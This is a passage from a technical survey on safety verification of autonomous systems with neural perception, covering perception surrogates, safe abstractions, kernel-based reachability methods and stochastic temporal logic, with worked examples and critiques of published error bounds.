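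For these vehicles, the perception model provides almost all of the speedup. The vehicle model from stage 2 already runs without images, and replacing it with a polynomial saves only seconds. Joshi and colleagues say that users can skip the polynomial if building it takes too much computation. They also tried other surrogates for stage 3. Ordinary polynomial regression passed 98.2 of 100 significance tests on average, close to the 98.8 for polynomial chaos, while small neural networks passed only 47.8. Gaussian processes, covered in the next section, can also predict both a mean and a spread.

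### Sets chosen for safety

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the final published version of the work cited in the opening section. Its model assigns a set of estimates to each true state. Data determine the set's location, while the safety requirement determines its size.

They divide the states into cells and write z* for the correct estimate in a given state. In each cell i, linear regression finds the matrix A_i and the vector b_i for which A_i·z* + b_i best predicts the network's output. This captures systematic errors, such as a tendency to report distances that are too small. The set for a state x in the cell is then a disc around the predicted output:

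M(x) = all estimates z with ‖z − (A_i·z* + b_i)‖ ≤ r_i.

An optimisation program searches all states in the cell for estimates that would make the controller violate the requirement, and finds the one closest to the disc's centre. The radius r_i is slightly smaller than the distance from the centre to that estimate, so every estimate in the disc is harmless, whether or not the network produces it.

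In a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, a vehicle is p metres to one side of a line. At every step it moves back by half the network's estimate of that distance, p̂, so its next position is p − p̂/2. Its distance from the line must never grow. The estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 0.9p + 0.1 metres and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

| True distance p | Harmless estimates | Centre | Radius | Share of estimates inside |
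|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 to 4 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 99.9% |
| 0.1 m | 0 to 0.4 m | 0.19 m | 0.19 m | 47% |
| 0 m | only 0 m | 0.1 m | no safe disc | 0% |

Hsieh and colleagues call the share in the last column the precision of the abstraction. They estimate it for each cell by running the network on at least 300 test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a cell's true precision is then at least the measured value minus 0.062, with 90% confidence. For this bound to hold for 160 cells at once, the margin must be about 0.11.

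The example also shows that precision can be lowest where the vehicle is safest. A vehicle exactly on the line can only move away from it, so even a tiny error violates the requirement. If the vehicle were instead required to stay within 2 metres of the line, any estimate between −4 and 4 metres would be acceptable at p = 0, and nearly all of the network's estimates would fall inside the disc.

### Lane tracking and crop rows

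Hsieh and colleagues applied the method to a simulated electric vehicle that uses LaneNet to stay in a lane 4 metres wide. They considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees from the lane's direction, which they divided into 40, 80 or 160 cells. They required that the tracking error, a single number combining distance and heading, not increase. Computing the disc for each cell took 7 to 10 seconds. They then used CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, to confirm that the controller's code satisfies the requirement if every estimate lies in its disc.

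With 160 cells, several had a measured precision above 90%. Smaller cells help because the linear model fits better and because one bad state no longer reduces the radius for a large area. As in the example, precision was very low near the centre of the lane, but these low values disappeared when Hsieh and colleagues required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit. Precision remained low in the corners of the range, where the vehicle is far to one side and points further outwards, a situation they describe as truly unsafe. In the earlier version of the article, they also tried measuring tracking error by distance alone, and the region of low precision became a band along the centre of the lane at every heading. The network was the same each time, so low precision does not by itself mean that the network is inaccurate.

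The test images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Precision rose when Hsieh and colleagues tested only two-lane roads, because the network's estimates varied less and more of them fell within the same disc. They do not report separate results for day and dawn, and they did not vary the road surface, so the experiment does not show how much light or surface affects precision.

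They also ran the vehicle with the coarsest abstraction in place of LaneNet, choosing a random estimate from the disc at each step. Over 50 three-second runs, the vehicle's average tracking error was close to the original system's. This is some evidence that the abstraction behaves like the network on average, but the runs are too short and too few to compare rare failures.

The other case study uses a farm robot of the same type as the one in *GAS*, with images from fields with three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. As before, precision was low where the tracking error is near zero and in the dangerous corners, and it improved with smaller cells. Hsieh and colleagues again combined all the fields and did not measure the effect of each crop separately.

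### A surrogate for a LiDAR detector

Some networks output continuous values only for objects they detect. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) describes a surrogate for one such network, which detects other road users in LiDAR scans. Simulating the scans and running the detector takes most of the time in a driving simulation. The surrogate, a small neural network, skips both steps. Its inputs are values that the simulator already has or can compute quickly, such as each object's position, speed and size and how much of it is hidden from view. It predicts both the probability that the detector would detect the object and a normal distribution for the position the detector would output.

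Sadeghi and colleagues tested whether the planner, the program that decides how to drive, behaves the same with the surrogate as with the detector. In their first scenario, a car follows another vehicle that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car. They compared the surrogate with three simpler models: one that gives the planner the true positions, one that adds random errors of a fixed size to them, and one that uses logistic regression to predict only missed detections. The last column below gives the average distance between the car's path under each model and its path with the real detector, as a share of that distance when the planner receives the true positions.

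| Perception model | Strongest braking (1 = full) | Time of strongest braking | Difference in path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 1 | 13.5 s | 0 |
| Neural surrogate | 1 | 13.5 s | 0.08 |
| Missed detections only | 0.52 | 15.8 s | 0.32 |
| Fixed random errors | 0.38 | 19.0 s | 0.98 |
| True positions | 0.09 | 19.9 s | 1 |

The model with fixed random errors reproduces the average size of the detector's position errors fairly well, but the car drives almost as if its perception were perfect because the model leaves out the missed detections that delay braking. Predicting only how often they occur is not enough either. The neural surrogate does better because its missed detections tend to occur in the same situations as the detector's.

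On a laptop processor, the surrogate reduced the total time per frame from 1.64 to 0.09 seconds, a factor of about 20. Detectors usually run much faster on graphics processors, so the saving would be smaller there.

A larger test used a different detector and the varied urban and motorway routes of the CARLA leaderboard, a public benchmark for simulated driving. The car collided with other vehicles 60 times with the real detector, 63 times with the surrogate and 23 times with true positions. The detector and surrogate differed more on other measures. The median time between collisions was 41 seconds with the detector, 63 with the surrogate and 471 with true positions, and the car completed 82% of its routes on average with the detector and 94% with the surrogate. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the difference in route completion to false alarms. The detector sometimes mistakes street furniture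 for an obstacle, which disrupts the planner, but the surrogate can only report objects that exist. The surrogate therefore doesn't reveal that the car gets stuck, although it gives a good estimate of the number of collisions.

### Conclusions from distributions and sets

GAS gives the probability that the farm robot stays safe for 100 steps. Developers and regulators usually want to know this probability, and they can use it to compare two controllers. It is only as accurate as the assumed distribution, especially for large errors. Like the Markov chains, GAS treats errors as independent over time.

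The discs of Hsieh and colleagues do not depend on this assumption. If every estimate in a run lies in its disc, the requirement holds throughout, even if all the errors point the same way. Engineers can also use the discs to see where the controller has more or less room for error, without assuming anything about how often errors occur.

Hsieh and colleagues warn that precision is not a probability of safety, partly because their test images give equal weight to conditions that may not be equally common. Precision also doesn't show how the errors are distributed over time. With a precision of 90%, one estimate in ten could fall outside the disc at random, or every estimate could fall outside it in one kind of field out of ten, where the robot would be much more likely to fail.

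To get a probability from the discs, an engineer would need a lower bound on the chance that the next estimate falls inside, whatever has happened before. If this chance were always at least 0.999, the union bound would limit the probability that at least one estimate falls outside within 100 steps to 0.1. With a lower bound of 0.9, the same calculation gives no guarantee after ten steps. The calculation would be conservative, since an estimate outside the disc is often harmless. However, 300 images per cell are far too few to establish a chance of 0.999. Conformal prediction, covered later, instead chooses the size of the set from the network's measured errors, so that it contains a stated share of them. The analyst then has to check whether the controller is safe for every estimate in the set.

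## Kernel-machine surrogates

A kernel machine stores its data, measures how similar a new input is to each stored input, and predicts the output as a weighted sum of these similarities. Unlike the surrogates in the previous section, it does not require the analyst to choose a form in advance, such as a straight line or a polynomial of degree 4.

Analysts use kernel machines either to approximate the function that a neural network computes or to learn the dynamics of the whole closed loop from observed pairs of a state and the next state, without modeling the network separately. The two uses are easy to confuse and involve almost identical calculations, but only the closed-loop version directly estimates the probability that the system stays safe.

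### Kernel regression with three points

A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how fast it falls. With σ = 1 metre, positions one metre apart have a similarity of 0.61, and positions two metres apart have a similarity of 0.14.

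Suppose that at true distances of 0, 1 and 2 metres from the centre line, a network reports 0.1, 0.9 and 1.5 metres. Kernel regression looks for a function

f(x) = a₁·k(0, x) + a₂·k(1, x) + a₃·k(2, x)

that passes through all three points. This gives three equations:

a₁ + 0.61a₂ + 0.14a₃ = 0.1

0.61a₁ + a₂ + 0.61a₃ = 0.9

0.14a₁ + 0.61a₂ + a₃ = 1.5

The solution is a₁ = −0.17, a₂ = 0.13 and a₃ = 1.45, which gives a prediction of 1.33 metres for a true distance of 1.5 metres. The numbers on the left-hand side form the Gram matrix G, which holds the similarity of every pair of data points.

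The same prediction is a weighted sum of the three reports. The weights are β(x) = G⁻¹k(x), where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the data points. At 1.5 metres the weights are −0.15, 0.68 and 0.49, so the prediction is −0.15 × 0.1 + 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 1.5 = 1.33. The weights depend on the positions of the data points, not on the network's reports there. They can be negative and need not add up to 1.

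Far from the data, every similarity is close to zero, and so is the prediction. For an aircraft 5 metres from the line, this surrogate estimates a distance of 0.02 metres.

Real data contain noise, so analysts usually add a constant λM to each diagonal entry of G, where M is the number of data points. This is called regularisation. If the constant is 0.1, the curve no longer passes exactly through the points, and at 2 metres it gives 1.37 instead of 1.5.

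Such sums and their limits make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of the kernel. Each function in this space has a norm, and the squared norm of a sum is Σ a_i·a_j·k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of data points. The norm is about 1.5 for the unregularised curve above. It is larger for functions that change a lot within one bandwidth or stay high over a region many bandwidths wide. The space of a Gaussian kernel contains only smooth functions, so it excludes a function that jumps from 1 to 0. This restriction matters for the error bounds below.

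### Kernels derived from a network

The Gaussian kernel has no connection with the network whose outputs it fits. The neural tangent kernel comes from the network itself. Let f_θ(x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, and let g(x) be the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter. The kernel is the product of two such lists:

NTK(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how training on one input changes the output for another. If the output at x′ is too high by e, a small training step on x′ with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η·e·g(x′), where g(x′) is the gradient of the output at x′ with respect to the parameters. This changes the output at x by about −η·e·NTK(x, x′).

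Suppose a network has one neuron, f(x) = w·tanh(vx), and both weights equal 1. Its derivative is tanh x with respect to w and x(1 − tanh² x) with respect to v. Multiplying each derivative's value at input 1 by its value at input 2 gives 0.73 for w and 0.06 for v. The kernel for these two inputs is the sum, 0.79.

Suppose training moves the parameters so little that the derivatives stay as they were. Then

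f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · g(x),

where θ₀ holds the starting values. Training the network then amounts to linear regression on the derivatives, and the result is a kernel machine. Earlier work proved that this happens for randomly initialised networks as their width goes to infinity. In a network of ordinary width, the derivatives change during training. The tangent kernel then gives the best function of this linear form, which may differ from the function that the trained network computes.

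Computing the tangent kernel is expensive because g(x) has one entry for each parameter. The conjugate kernel keeps only the derivatives for the last layer, so that

CK(x, x′) = 1 + z(x) · z(x′),

where z(x) lists the values of the last hidden layer and the 1 comes from the constant added to the output. Computing it for two inputs costs no more than running the network on both.

In *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kernel, which takes less computation, can replace the full one. They trained 100 small networks to approximate smooth functions of one variable, extracted both kernels from each network, and fitted kernel machines to the same training data. For networks with the smooth tanh activation function, both kernel machines had clearly lower test errors than the networks they came from, and the difference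 between the two machines' errors was small.

With ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero, however, the conjugate kernel was only slightly better than the network, and the tangent kernel was the worst of the three. Qadeer and colleagues explain that the slope of ReLU jumps at the kink, so the tangent kernel builds its predictions from discontinuous functions. The resulting predictions fit the training data well but are poor between data points.

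Qadeer and colleagues fitted the kernel machines to the correct answers, and with tanh the results were more accurate than the networks. This is a drawback for safety analysis because a surrogate for a perception network should make the same mistakes as the network. A more accurate surrogate would make the vehicle look safer than it is.

An analyst could instead fit the conjugate kernel to the network's own outputs. The network's output is already a weighted sum of the values in z(x), so with enough data the fit would recover the last layer. The surrogate would still need to compute z(x) by running the image through all the earlier layers, which the abstraction is supposed to remove. Qadeer and colleagues instead recommend using the conjugate kernel to improve a trained network, which takes little computation because fitting the kernel is equivalent to retraining the last layer.

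A kernel surrogate that simplifies the closed loop has to start from the true state, as in the three-point example. The analyst then needs to know how far to trust its predictions between the data points.

### What the variance of a Gaussian process measures

A Gaussian process adds error bars to kernel regression. The analyst assumes that the values of an unknown function at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, in which the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) is k(x, x′). Given the data, the value at each new input again has a normal distribution. Its mean is the kernel regression described above, and its variance is

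v(x) = k(x, x) − Σ_i β_i(x)·k(x_i, x).

In the three-point example, the standard deviation is 0.13 metres at a true distance of 1.5 metres and 1.00 metre at 5 metres. The large value correctly indicates that the prediction of 0.02 metres at 5 metres is unreliable.

The variance v(x) measures epistemic uncertainty about the surrogate's curve, which is large where data are sparse. It does not measure how likely the network is to be wrong, because the network's outputs do not appear in the formula. If the network had output zero at all three positions, the same kernel would give the same variance, even though two of the outputs would be wrong by a metre or more. The outputs can affect the variance indirectly, because analysts usually choose the kernel's bandwidth and scale to suit the data.

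More data can therefore make the surrogate's variance tiny while the network remains unreliable. Suppose that at 2 metres the network's estimate is correct for nine images out of ten and zero for the tenth. With 10,000 images from that position, the surrogate's mean is very close to 1.8 metres and its variance is almost zero.

Analysts can add a second variance for the scatter between images taken at the same position. The standard version assumes that this scatter is normally distributed and equally large at every position. Like the error model in *GAS*, it can badly underestimate rare large errors, which the network in this example makes.

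### Learning the closed loop from observed moves

Other kernel methods require no assumption about the shape of the errors. Thorpe and Oishi (2019), in *Model-Free Stochastic Reachability Using Kernel Distribution Embeddings*, treat the sensor, network, controller and vehicle as a single black box. They use M observed transitions, each consisting of a state x_i and the state y_i one time step later, to estimate the probability that the system stays in a safe set for N steps and ends in a target set.

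The central object is the conditional distribution embedding,

m(x) = the average of k(Y, ·) over the possible next states Y from x.

Here k(Y, ·) is a bump centred on Y, so m(x) is a smoothed version of the distribution of the system's next state. With a Gaussian kernel, no two distributions give the same m(x). For any function f in the kernel's space, the inner product of f and m(x) is the expected value of f(Y), so one estimate of m(x) is enough to estimate all such expectations.

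The estimate uses the regularised weights from kernel regression, applied to the observed next states:

E[f(Y)] ≈ Σ_i β_i(x)·f(y_i), with β(x) = (G + λM·I)⁻¹k(x),

where I is the identity matrix. No equations of motion or error distributions are required. Thorpe and Oishi also multiply the weights by a normalising constant.

The method computes a safety probability by working backwards from the last step. Let V_t(x) be the probability that a system in state x at time t succeeds.

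1. At the final time N, set V_N to 1 for each sampled next state in the target set and to 0 for the others.
2. For each earlier time t, compute V_t(x) = Σ_i β_i(x)·V_{t+1}(y_i) at every sampled next state that is safe. Set V_t to 0 at the unsafe ones.
3. At time 0, compute the same sum for the starting state of interest.

This is the opening section's recursion for a Markov chain, with the weights β_i(x) in place of transition probabilities. If the controller does not change over time, the program computes the weights once and reuses them at each step.

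Suppose a vehicle is safe within 2.5 metres of the line and has been observed moving from 0 to 0.2 metres, from 1 to 0.4 and from 2 to 2.6. For a vehicle at 1.5 metres, the weights calculated earlier for these moves are −0.15, 0.68 and 0.49. Only the first two moves ended safely, so the estimated probability of staying safe for one step is −0.15 + 0.68, or about 0.52.

For two steps, the program first computes the one-step values at 0.2 and 0.4 metres. These are 1.10 and 1.16, which are impossible as probabilities. The two-step estimate from 1.5 metres is 0.62, which is higher than the one-step estimate, even though a vehicle cannot be more likely to stay safe for two steps than for one. Such errors shrink with more data, but nothing in the formula keeps the estimates between 0 and 1.

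Like the Markov chains, the method assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. If low sun lasts for many steps and is not part of x, the result therefore has the same fault as the pooled TaxiNet model. Unlike with *GAS*, changing the controller also requires new data, because the controller affects the observed moves.

### Accuracy and speed in the experiments

In *State-Based Confidence Bounds for Data-Driven Stochastic Reachability Using Hilbert Space Embeddings*, Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi (2020) extended the tests to systems with neural controllers. The table combines their results with those of the 2019 article. A double integrator is an object described by its position and speed, here pushed by random disturbances. The cart-pole is a cart that must keep a pole upright.

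| System | Controller | Observed moves | Steps | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (2019) | none | 1,024 | 3 | 0.074 |
| Double integrator (2020) | none | 2,500 | 5 | 0.116 |
| Spacecraft docking | conventional | 883 | 5 | not measured |
| Cart-pole, linearised | neural network | 12,234 | 10 | not measured |
| Cart-pole, nonlinear | neural network | 10,000 | 600 | not measured |

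The double-integrator errors are measured against an accurate solution computed from the known equations. In the 2020 test, the average error was 0.012. In the 2019 test, the largest errors lay along ridges near two corners of the safe region. An object in these corners is close to the limit and moving towards it, so its safety probability changes steeply. An average error of 0.01 is good for many purposes, but ten times as large as a failure probability of one in a thousand.

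For the double integrator, Thorpe and colleagues included starting states outside the safe set because, they explain, the regression would otherwise give every state a safety probability of 1. Even a large sample can miss a narrow region of failures, and the method would then give similarly high safety probabilities there.

Thorpe and Oishi timed their method on two examples, neither of which contains a neural network. In the docking problem, one spacecraft approaches another and must stay inside a cone in which the two can see each other. Their method computed the safety probability for 10,201 starting states in 0.48 seconds, while an existing method that uses the equations of motion took 34.5 seconds. For the double integrator, their method took 0.43 seconds, the existing method took 24.4 seconds, and dynamic programming, which provided the accurate solution, took 31.8 seconds.

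The two cart-pole systems do, but Thorpe and colleagues had no exact answers to compare with. For the nonlinear one, the computed probability of success is higher when the pole leans to the positive side. This difference could reflect a real weakness of the controller or chance in the data. The 10,000 moves come from just ten simulated runs, and successive moves within a run start from nearly the same state.

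Both neural controllers read the state directly, without a camera. The method would accept data from a camera-based system in the same form, but these experiments do not test how well it would handle a perception network's errors.

### A bound on the error

Thorpe and colleagues also derive a finite-sample bound, meaning one that holds for a given number of observations. For a Gaussian kernel, they claim that with probability at least 1 − ε the error made in one step of the recursion is at most

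B(x) = 2·√(Σ_i β_i(x)²) + 3·√(ln(1/ε) / (2λ²M)).

The first term depends on the state. If the estimate at x uses n nearby observations, each weighted 1/n, this term is 2/√n, or 0.2 for 100 observations. It is larger in regions with little data, so the bound can show where more observations would help. The second term is the same everywhere. For a run of N steps, the total error is at most N·B(x) if B(x) bounds the error at every step.

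The second term makes the bound very loose. For the estimates to converge to the true values, λ must go to zero as M grows, but slowly enough for λ³M to go to infinity. The choice λ = M^(−1/4) satisfies both conditions. With 2,500 observations and 95% confidence, the second term is then 0.52 for a single step. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.8 million observations.

A larger λ shrinks the second term but pulls the estimates towards zero. If λ is 1 and every observed move is safe, the second term is only 0.07, but the typical one-step safety estimate at the observed states is at most one half unless a normalising constant corrects it.

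Thorpe and colleagues describe the gap between their upper and lower bounds for the double integrator as small, but the published graphs add and subtract B(x) only once for a five-step run. For the nonlinear cart-pole, the total bound would be 600 times B(x).

The theorem has three main assumptions. The kernel must be bounded, which the Gaussian kernel is. The observations must be independent, which is doubtful for moves taken from ten runs. Every function V_t from time 1 onwards must belong to the kernel's space and have a norm of at most 1.

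The last assumption fails in the problems the method is meant for. V_N jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the target set, and the space of a Gaussian kernel contains only continuous functions. A smooth approximation of V_N would belong to the space, but its norm would be too large. In the double-integrator test, the target is a square 2 units wide and the bandwidth is 0.1. Any function in the space that equals 1 at 25 points spread evenly over that square, 0.5 units apart, has a norm of about 5 or more. The error bound grows in proportion to the norm, so it would have to be at least five times as large.

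The published proof also has a gap, because it treats an operator on the kernel's space as an ordinary number, so at least the constants in the bound need checking. The comparison with the known solution is therefore better evidence of the method's accuracy than the theorem is, but the comparison covers only a simple system without a network.

### Reachable sets from separating kernels

Sometimes the analyst wants to know which states the system can reach, without a probability for each. Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi (2020), in *Learning Approximate Forward Reachable Sets Using Separating Kernels*, estimate this set from the final states x_1, …, x_M of M simulated runs. They give each possible state x the score

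F(x) = k(x)ᵀ(G + λM·I)⁻¹k(x),

where k(x) again lists the similarities between x and the data points, and the raised T turns this list into a row. The score is high near the observed final states and falls towards zero away from them. The lowest score among the observed states serves as the threshold, and every state that scores at least as high belongs to the estimated set.

This requires a separating kernel, meaning that for any closed set and any point outside it, the kernel's space contains a function that is zero on the set and nonzero at the point. Thorpe and colleagues use the Abel kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), which has a sharp peak. The Gaussian kernel does not qualify, because the functions in its space are so smooth that any function that is zero throughout an interval is zero everywhere.

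Under mild conditions, the estimated set converges to the true one as the number of runs grows and λ shrinks. Another result bounds the error in the score, but with an unspecified constant. At best, this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of runs, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. With a finite number of runs, the estimate may leave out reachable states. For example, with only two observed final states, the rule excludes the point halfway between them, however close they are.

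Two of the test systems have neural controllers that read the state directly. One is a cart with a rotating weight that damps its oscillations, known as TORA, and the other is a drone with twelve state variables. Thorpe and colleagues simulated 50 runs of each. Computing the sets took 52.9 seconds for 200 steps of TORA and 12.8 seconds for 50 steps of the drone. Tools that enclose all possible states in boxes have difficulty with the drone because its paths spread apart before they come together.

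The computed sets surround the simulated paths, but the threshold guarantees this for the final states used to build them. Fifty runs also provide little information about rare outcomes. An outcome with a 1% probability has a 60% chance of never occurring in 50 runs. If none of the runs ends near an obstacle, the estimated set will probably not touch the obstacle.

For spacecraft docking, the disturbances were normally distributed with known variances, so Thorpe and colleagues could compare their estimate with ellipses calculated from those variances. The estimate and the ellipses looked similar after 100 runs of five steps, and the computation took 1.6 seconds. The spacecraft followed a precomputed sequence of commands and had no neural controller.

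### The cost of the Gram matrix

All these methods need the Gram matrix, which has M rows and M columns for M observations. Storing it takes about 50 megabytes for 2,500 observations and 1.2 gigabytes for the 12,234 moves of the linearised cart-pole. The 181,000 detection results that Cleaveland and colleagues collected in CARLA would need 262 gigabytes. The time to invert the matrix grows as M³, so twice as many observations take eight times as long.

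*SOCKS* (Thorpe and Oishi, 2022), a Python toolbox that contains both the safety-probability and the reachable-set methods, does the calculations in batches to reduce memory use. This gives the same result but takes longer. *SOCKS* can also design controllers from observed moves, and took 0.2 seconds to compute one for spacecraft docking from 2,500 moves. Thorpe and Oishi point out that the toolbox does not prevent the system from entering dangerous states during data collection.

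Random Fourier features avoid the large matrix by approximating the kernel. A Gaussian kernel equals the average of cos(ω(x − x′)) over frequencies ω drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ. The program draws D frequencies at random and averages over those. Because

cos(ω(x − x′)) = cos ωx · cos ωx′ + sin ωx · sin ωx′,

it can turn each state into a list of 2D numbers and compute the similarity of two states by multiplying their lists. Kernel regression then becomes ordinary linear regression on these numbers, with a matrix of 2D rows and columns in place of the Gram matrix. With 500 frequencies, that matrix takes 8 megabytes however many observations there are. The price is a random error in each similarity, with a standard deviation of up to about 0.03.

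The random-frequency approximation saves time only if there are many more observations than frequencies. *SReachTools Kernel Module* (Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi, 2020) reports that the double integrator with 2,500 observations took 0.72 seconds with the full Gram matrix and 2.78 seconds with 5,000 random frequencies.

The number of state variables has much less effect on the computing time, because it matters only when the program evaluates the kernel. Thorpe and Oishi tested the method on a chain of integrators with 10,000 state variables and 1,024 observed moves, and the computation took 31 seconds for one starting state. The test shows that the method is fast, but not that it is accurate. If the observations are spread over the whole safe set, the similarity between any two of them is practically zero at the test's bandwidth of 0.1, so they provide almost no information about the states in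 between. Thorpe and Oishi acknowledge that systems with more state variables need more observations, and suggest collecting them only around the states of interest.

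## Stochastic temporal-logic models

The abstractions in the previous sections mostly describe a single time step, giving either the network's estimate for a given state or the system's next state. To predict behaviour over several seconds, the analyst chains these steps together, usually assuming that errors are independent. A later section examines the consequences of this assumption. A temporal-logic formula can describe behaviour over a whole period directly, for example "with probability at least 0.95, the position error falls below 1 metre within 2 seconds". This formula sets a limit on how long the network's mistakes last, and an analyst can test it on recordings without modelling the individual steps.

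### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes numbers that vary over time, and its operators have time limits. Its simplest formulas compare a signal with a constant, such as e < 1, where e(t) is the distance in metres between the estimated and the true position. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has three temporal operators:

- G_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
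- F_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment in that period.
- φ U_[a,b] ψ means that ψ holds at some moment in that period and φ holds until then.

STL also assigns a number, the robustness value ρ, to each pair of formula and signal. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) describes it as an approximate distance between the signal and the nearest signals that only just satisfy or violate the formula. The signal satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. For the formula e < 1, the robustness at time t is 1 − e(t). "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value in its period, and F takes the largest.

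Suppose the error e must return to under 1 metre within 2 seconds, starting from any of the first four readings below. The formula is G_[0,3] F_[0,2] (e < 1).

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error e (m) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Robustness of e < 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Robustness of F_[0,2] (e < 1) | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | | |

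Each entry in the last row is the largest of three successive entries in the row above. The smallest entry in the last row is −0.2, so the signal violates the requirement by 0.2 metres, because the error exceeds 1 metre at 1 second and is still 1.2 metres at 3 seconds. If the error at 3 seconds had been 0.9 metres, the robustness would have been 0.1. The signal would then have still satisfied the requirement if every reading had changed by less than 0.1 metres.

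### Two places for the probability

When the signal is random, the analyst can attach a probability to the whole formula or to the comparison inside it:

- P(F_[0,2] (e < 1)) ≥ 0.95 means that in at least 95% of runs, the error is below 1 metre at some moment in the two seconds.
- F_[0,2] (P(e < 1) ≥ 0.95) means that there is one particular moment at which the error is below 1 metre in at least 95% of runs.

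The second requirement is stricter. If the error is small only at 1 second in half the runs and only at 2 seconds in the other half, every run recovers in time, but the error is never small in more than half the runs at once.

Putting the probability inside G gives a weaker requirement than putting it outside. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, the error is below 1 metre in 95% of runs. If the same 5% of runs miss this bound at every step, 95% of runs stay below 1 metre throughout. If the errors are independent across steps, only 0.95^20 ≈ 36% do. If each run misses the bound at exactly one step, no run does.

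An analyst can estimate the outer probability by counting runs. Fifty-nine independent runs without a violation are enough to show with 95% confidence that it is at least 0.95. Each run counts only once, so similarity among the images within a run does not matter here, although it did for the CARLA detection data. The runs must still represent operating conditions.

### Fitting a stochastic model and inferring formulas

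Deshmukh, Kyriakis and Bogdan (2018), in *Stochastic Temporal Logic Abstractions*, propose fitting a stochastic model to data and then inferring temporal-logic formulas from the model rather than directly from the data. They note that existing models of uncertainty typically assume either that the future depends only on the present state (the Markov assumption) or that the uncertainty is Gaussian. Their framework uses generalized master equations, which require neither assumption.

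A master equation, a common tool in statistical physics, describes how probabilities change over time. Let p_i(t) be the probability that the signal is in class i at time t, for example that the error is between 1 and 2 metres. The ordinary master equation is

dp_i/dt = Σ_j [w_ij·p_j(t) − w_ji·p_i(t)],

where w_ij is the rate of moving from class j to class i. The first term is the probability flowing into class i and the second is the probability flowing out. With fixed rates, this is a Markov chain in continuous time. In its usual form, the generalized equation replaces each rate with a function K of the time that has passed:

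dp_i/dt = Σ_j ∫₀ᵗ [K_ij(t − s)·p_j(s) − K_ji(t − s)·p_i(s)] ds.

The flow at time t can now depend on the probabilities at every earlier time s.

Memory matters for requirements about how long an error lasts. Suppose a shadow always causes an estimation error that lasts exactly three steps. A Markov chain with one good and one bad state and the same average error duration ends the error with probability 1/3 at each step, so it gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56 that the error is over within two steps. The true probability is zero. A model with memory can represent the fixed duration. Its class probabilities can also follow any distribution, so it can include the rare large errors that a normal distribution misses.

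This flexibility requires more data. With five error classes, a Markov chain has 20 rates between different classes. A memory that reaches back 2 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds raises this to 400 numbers to estimate. The equation gives only the probability of each class at each moment. That is enough to check formulas whose temporal operators apply to these probabilities, but the probability that a run recovers in time also depends on how errors at different moments are related. To compute it, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as that the past stops mattering once the signal enters a new class.

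Deshmukh and colleagues proposed the framework for a system's environment, not for a neural network. To apply it to a network's error signal, an analyst would need continuous recordings with the true position at every moment, since a shuffled set of test images does not show how long errors last. The error also depends on the true state, which earlier errors affect through the controller. The model would therefore have to include the state, or the analyst would have to make new recordings after every change to the controller. The analyst would also need separate recordings for lighting and other environment conditions.

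Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan (2019) introduced Stochastic Temporal Logic (StTL) in *Specification Mining and Robust Design under Uncertainty*. They define a robustness value for probabilistic formulas, design controllers to maximise it, and infer formula parameters from recorded outputs. Their two case studies are automotive.

One simple robustness value for a probabilistic formula is the margin by which a probability exceeds its limit. Suppose the error is below 1 metre with probability 0.70 now, 0.90 after 1 second and 0.97 after 2 seconds. The margins for a limit of 0.95 are −0.25, −0.05 and 0.02, so F_[0,2] (P(e < 1) ≥ 0.95) has a robustness of 0.02. Because this margin is in probability rather than metres, it does not show whether the error in the remaining 3% of runs is 1.1 metres or 50 metres.

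Parameter inference starts from a formula with unspecified constants, such as p and τ in "with probability at least p, the error falls below 1 metre within τ seconds". Suppose a team has recorded 200 independent episodes in which the error rose above 1 metre.

| Time limit τ | Recovered in time | Share | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 150 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 2 s | 192 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
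| 3 s | 198 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The data support a 0.95 probability of recovery within 3 seconds, but not within 2. If the team chooses the time limit after seeing the table, it should check the resulting formula on new recordings.

The useful time limit depends on how long the rest of the system can tolerate an error. Mohammadinejad and colleagues describe a way to find such conditions automatically. Given a component and a requirement on its output, their algorithm searches for an STL formula on the input that guarantees the requirement:

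1. Sample input signals, run the component on each, and label them good or bad according to whether the output meets the requirement.
2. Go through formulas with open parameters, from short to long. For each one, use a decision tree to find the parameter values that best separate good signals from bad ones.
3. When a formula is accurate enough, search for an input that satisfies it but leads to a bad output. If there is one, continue with step 2.

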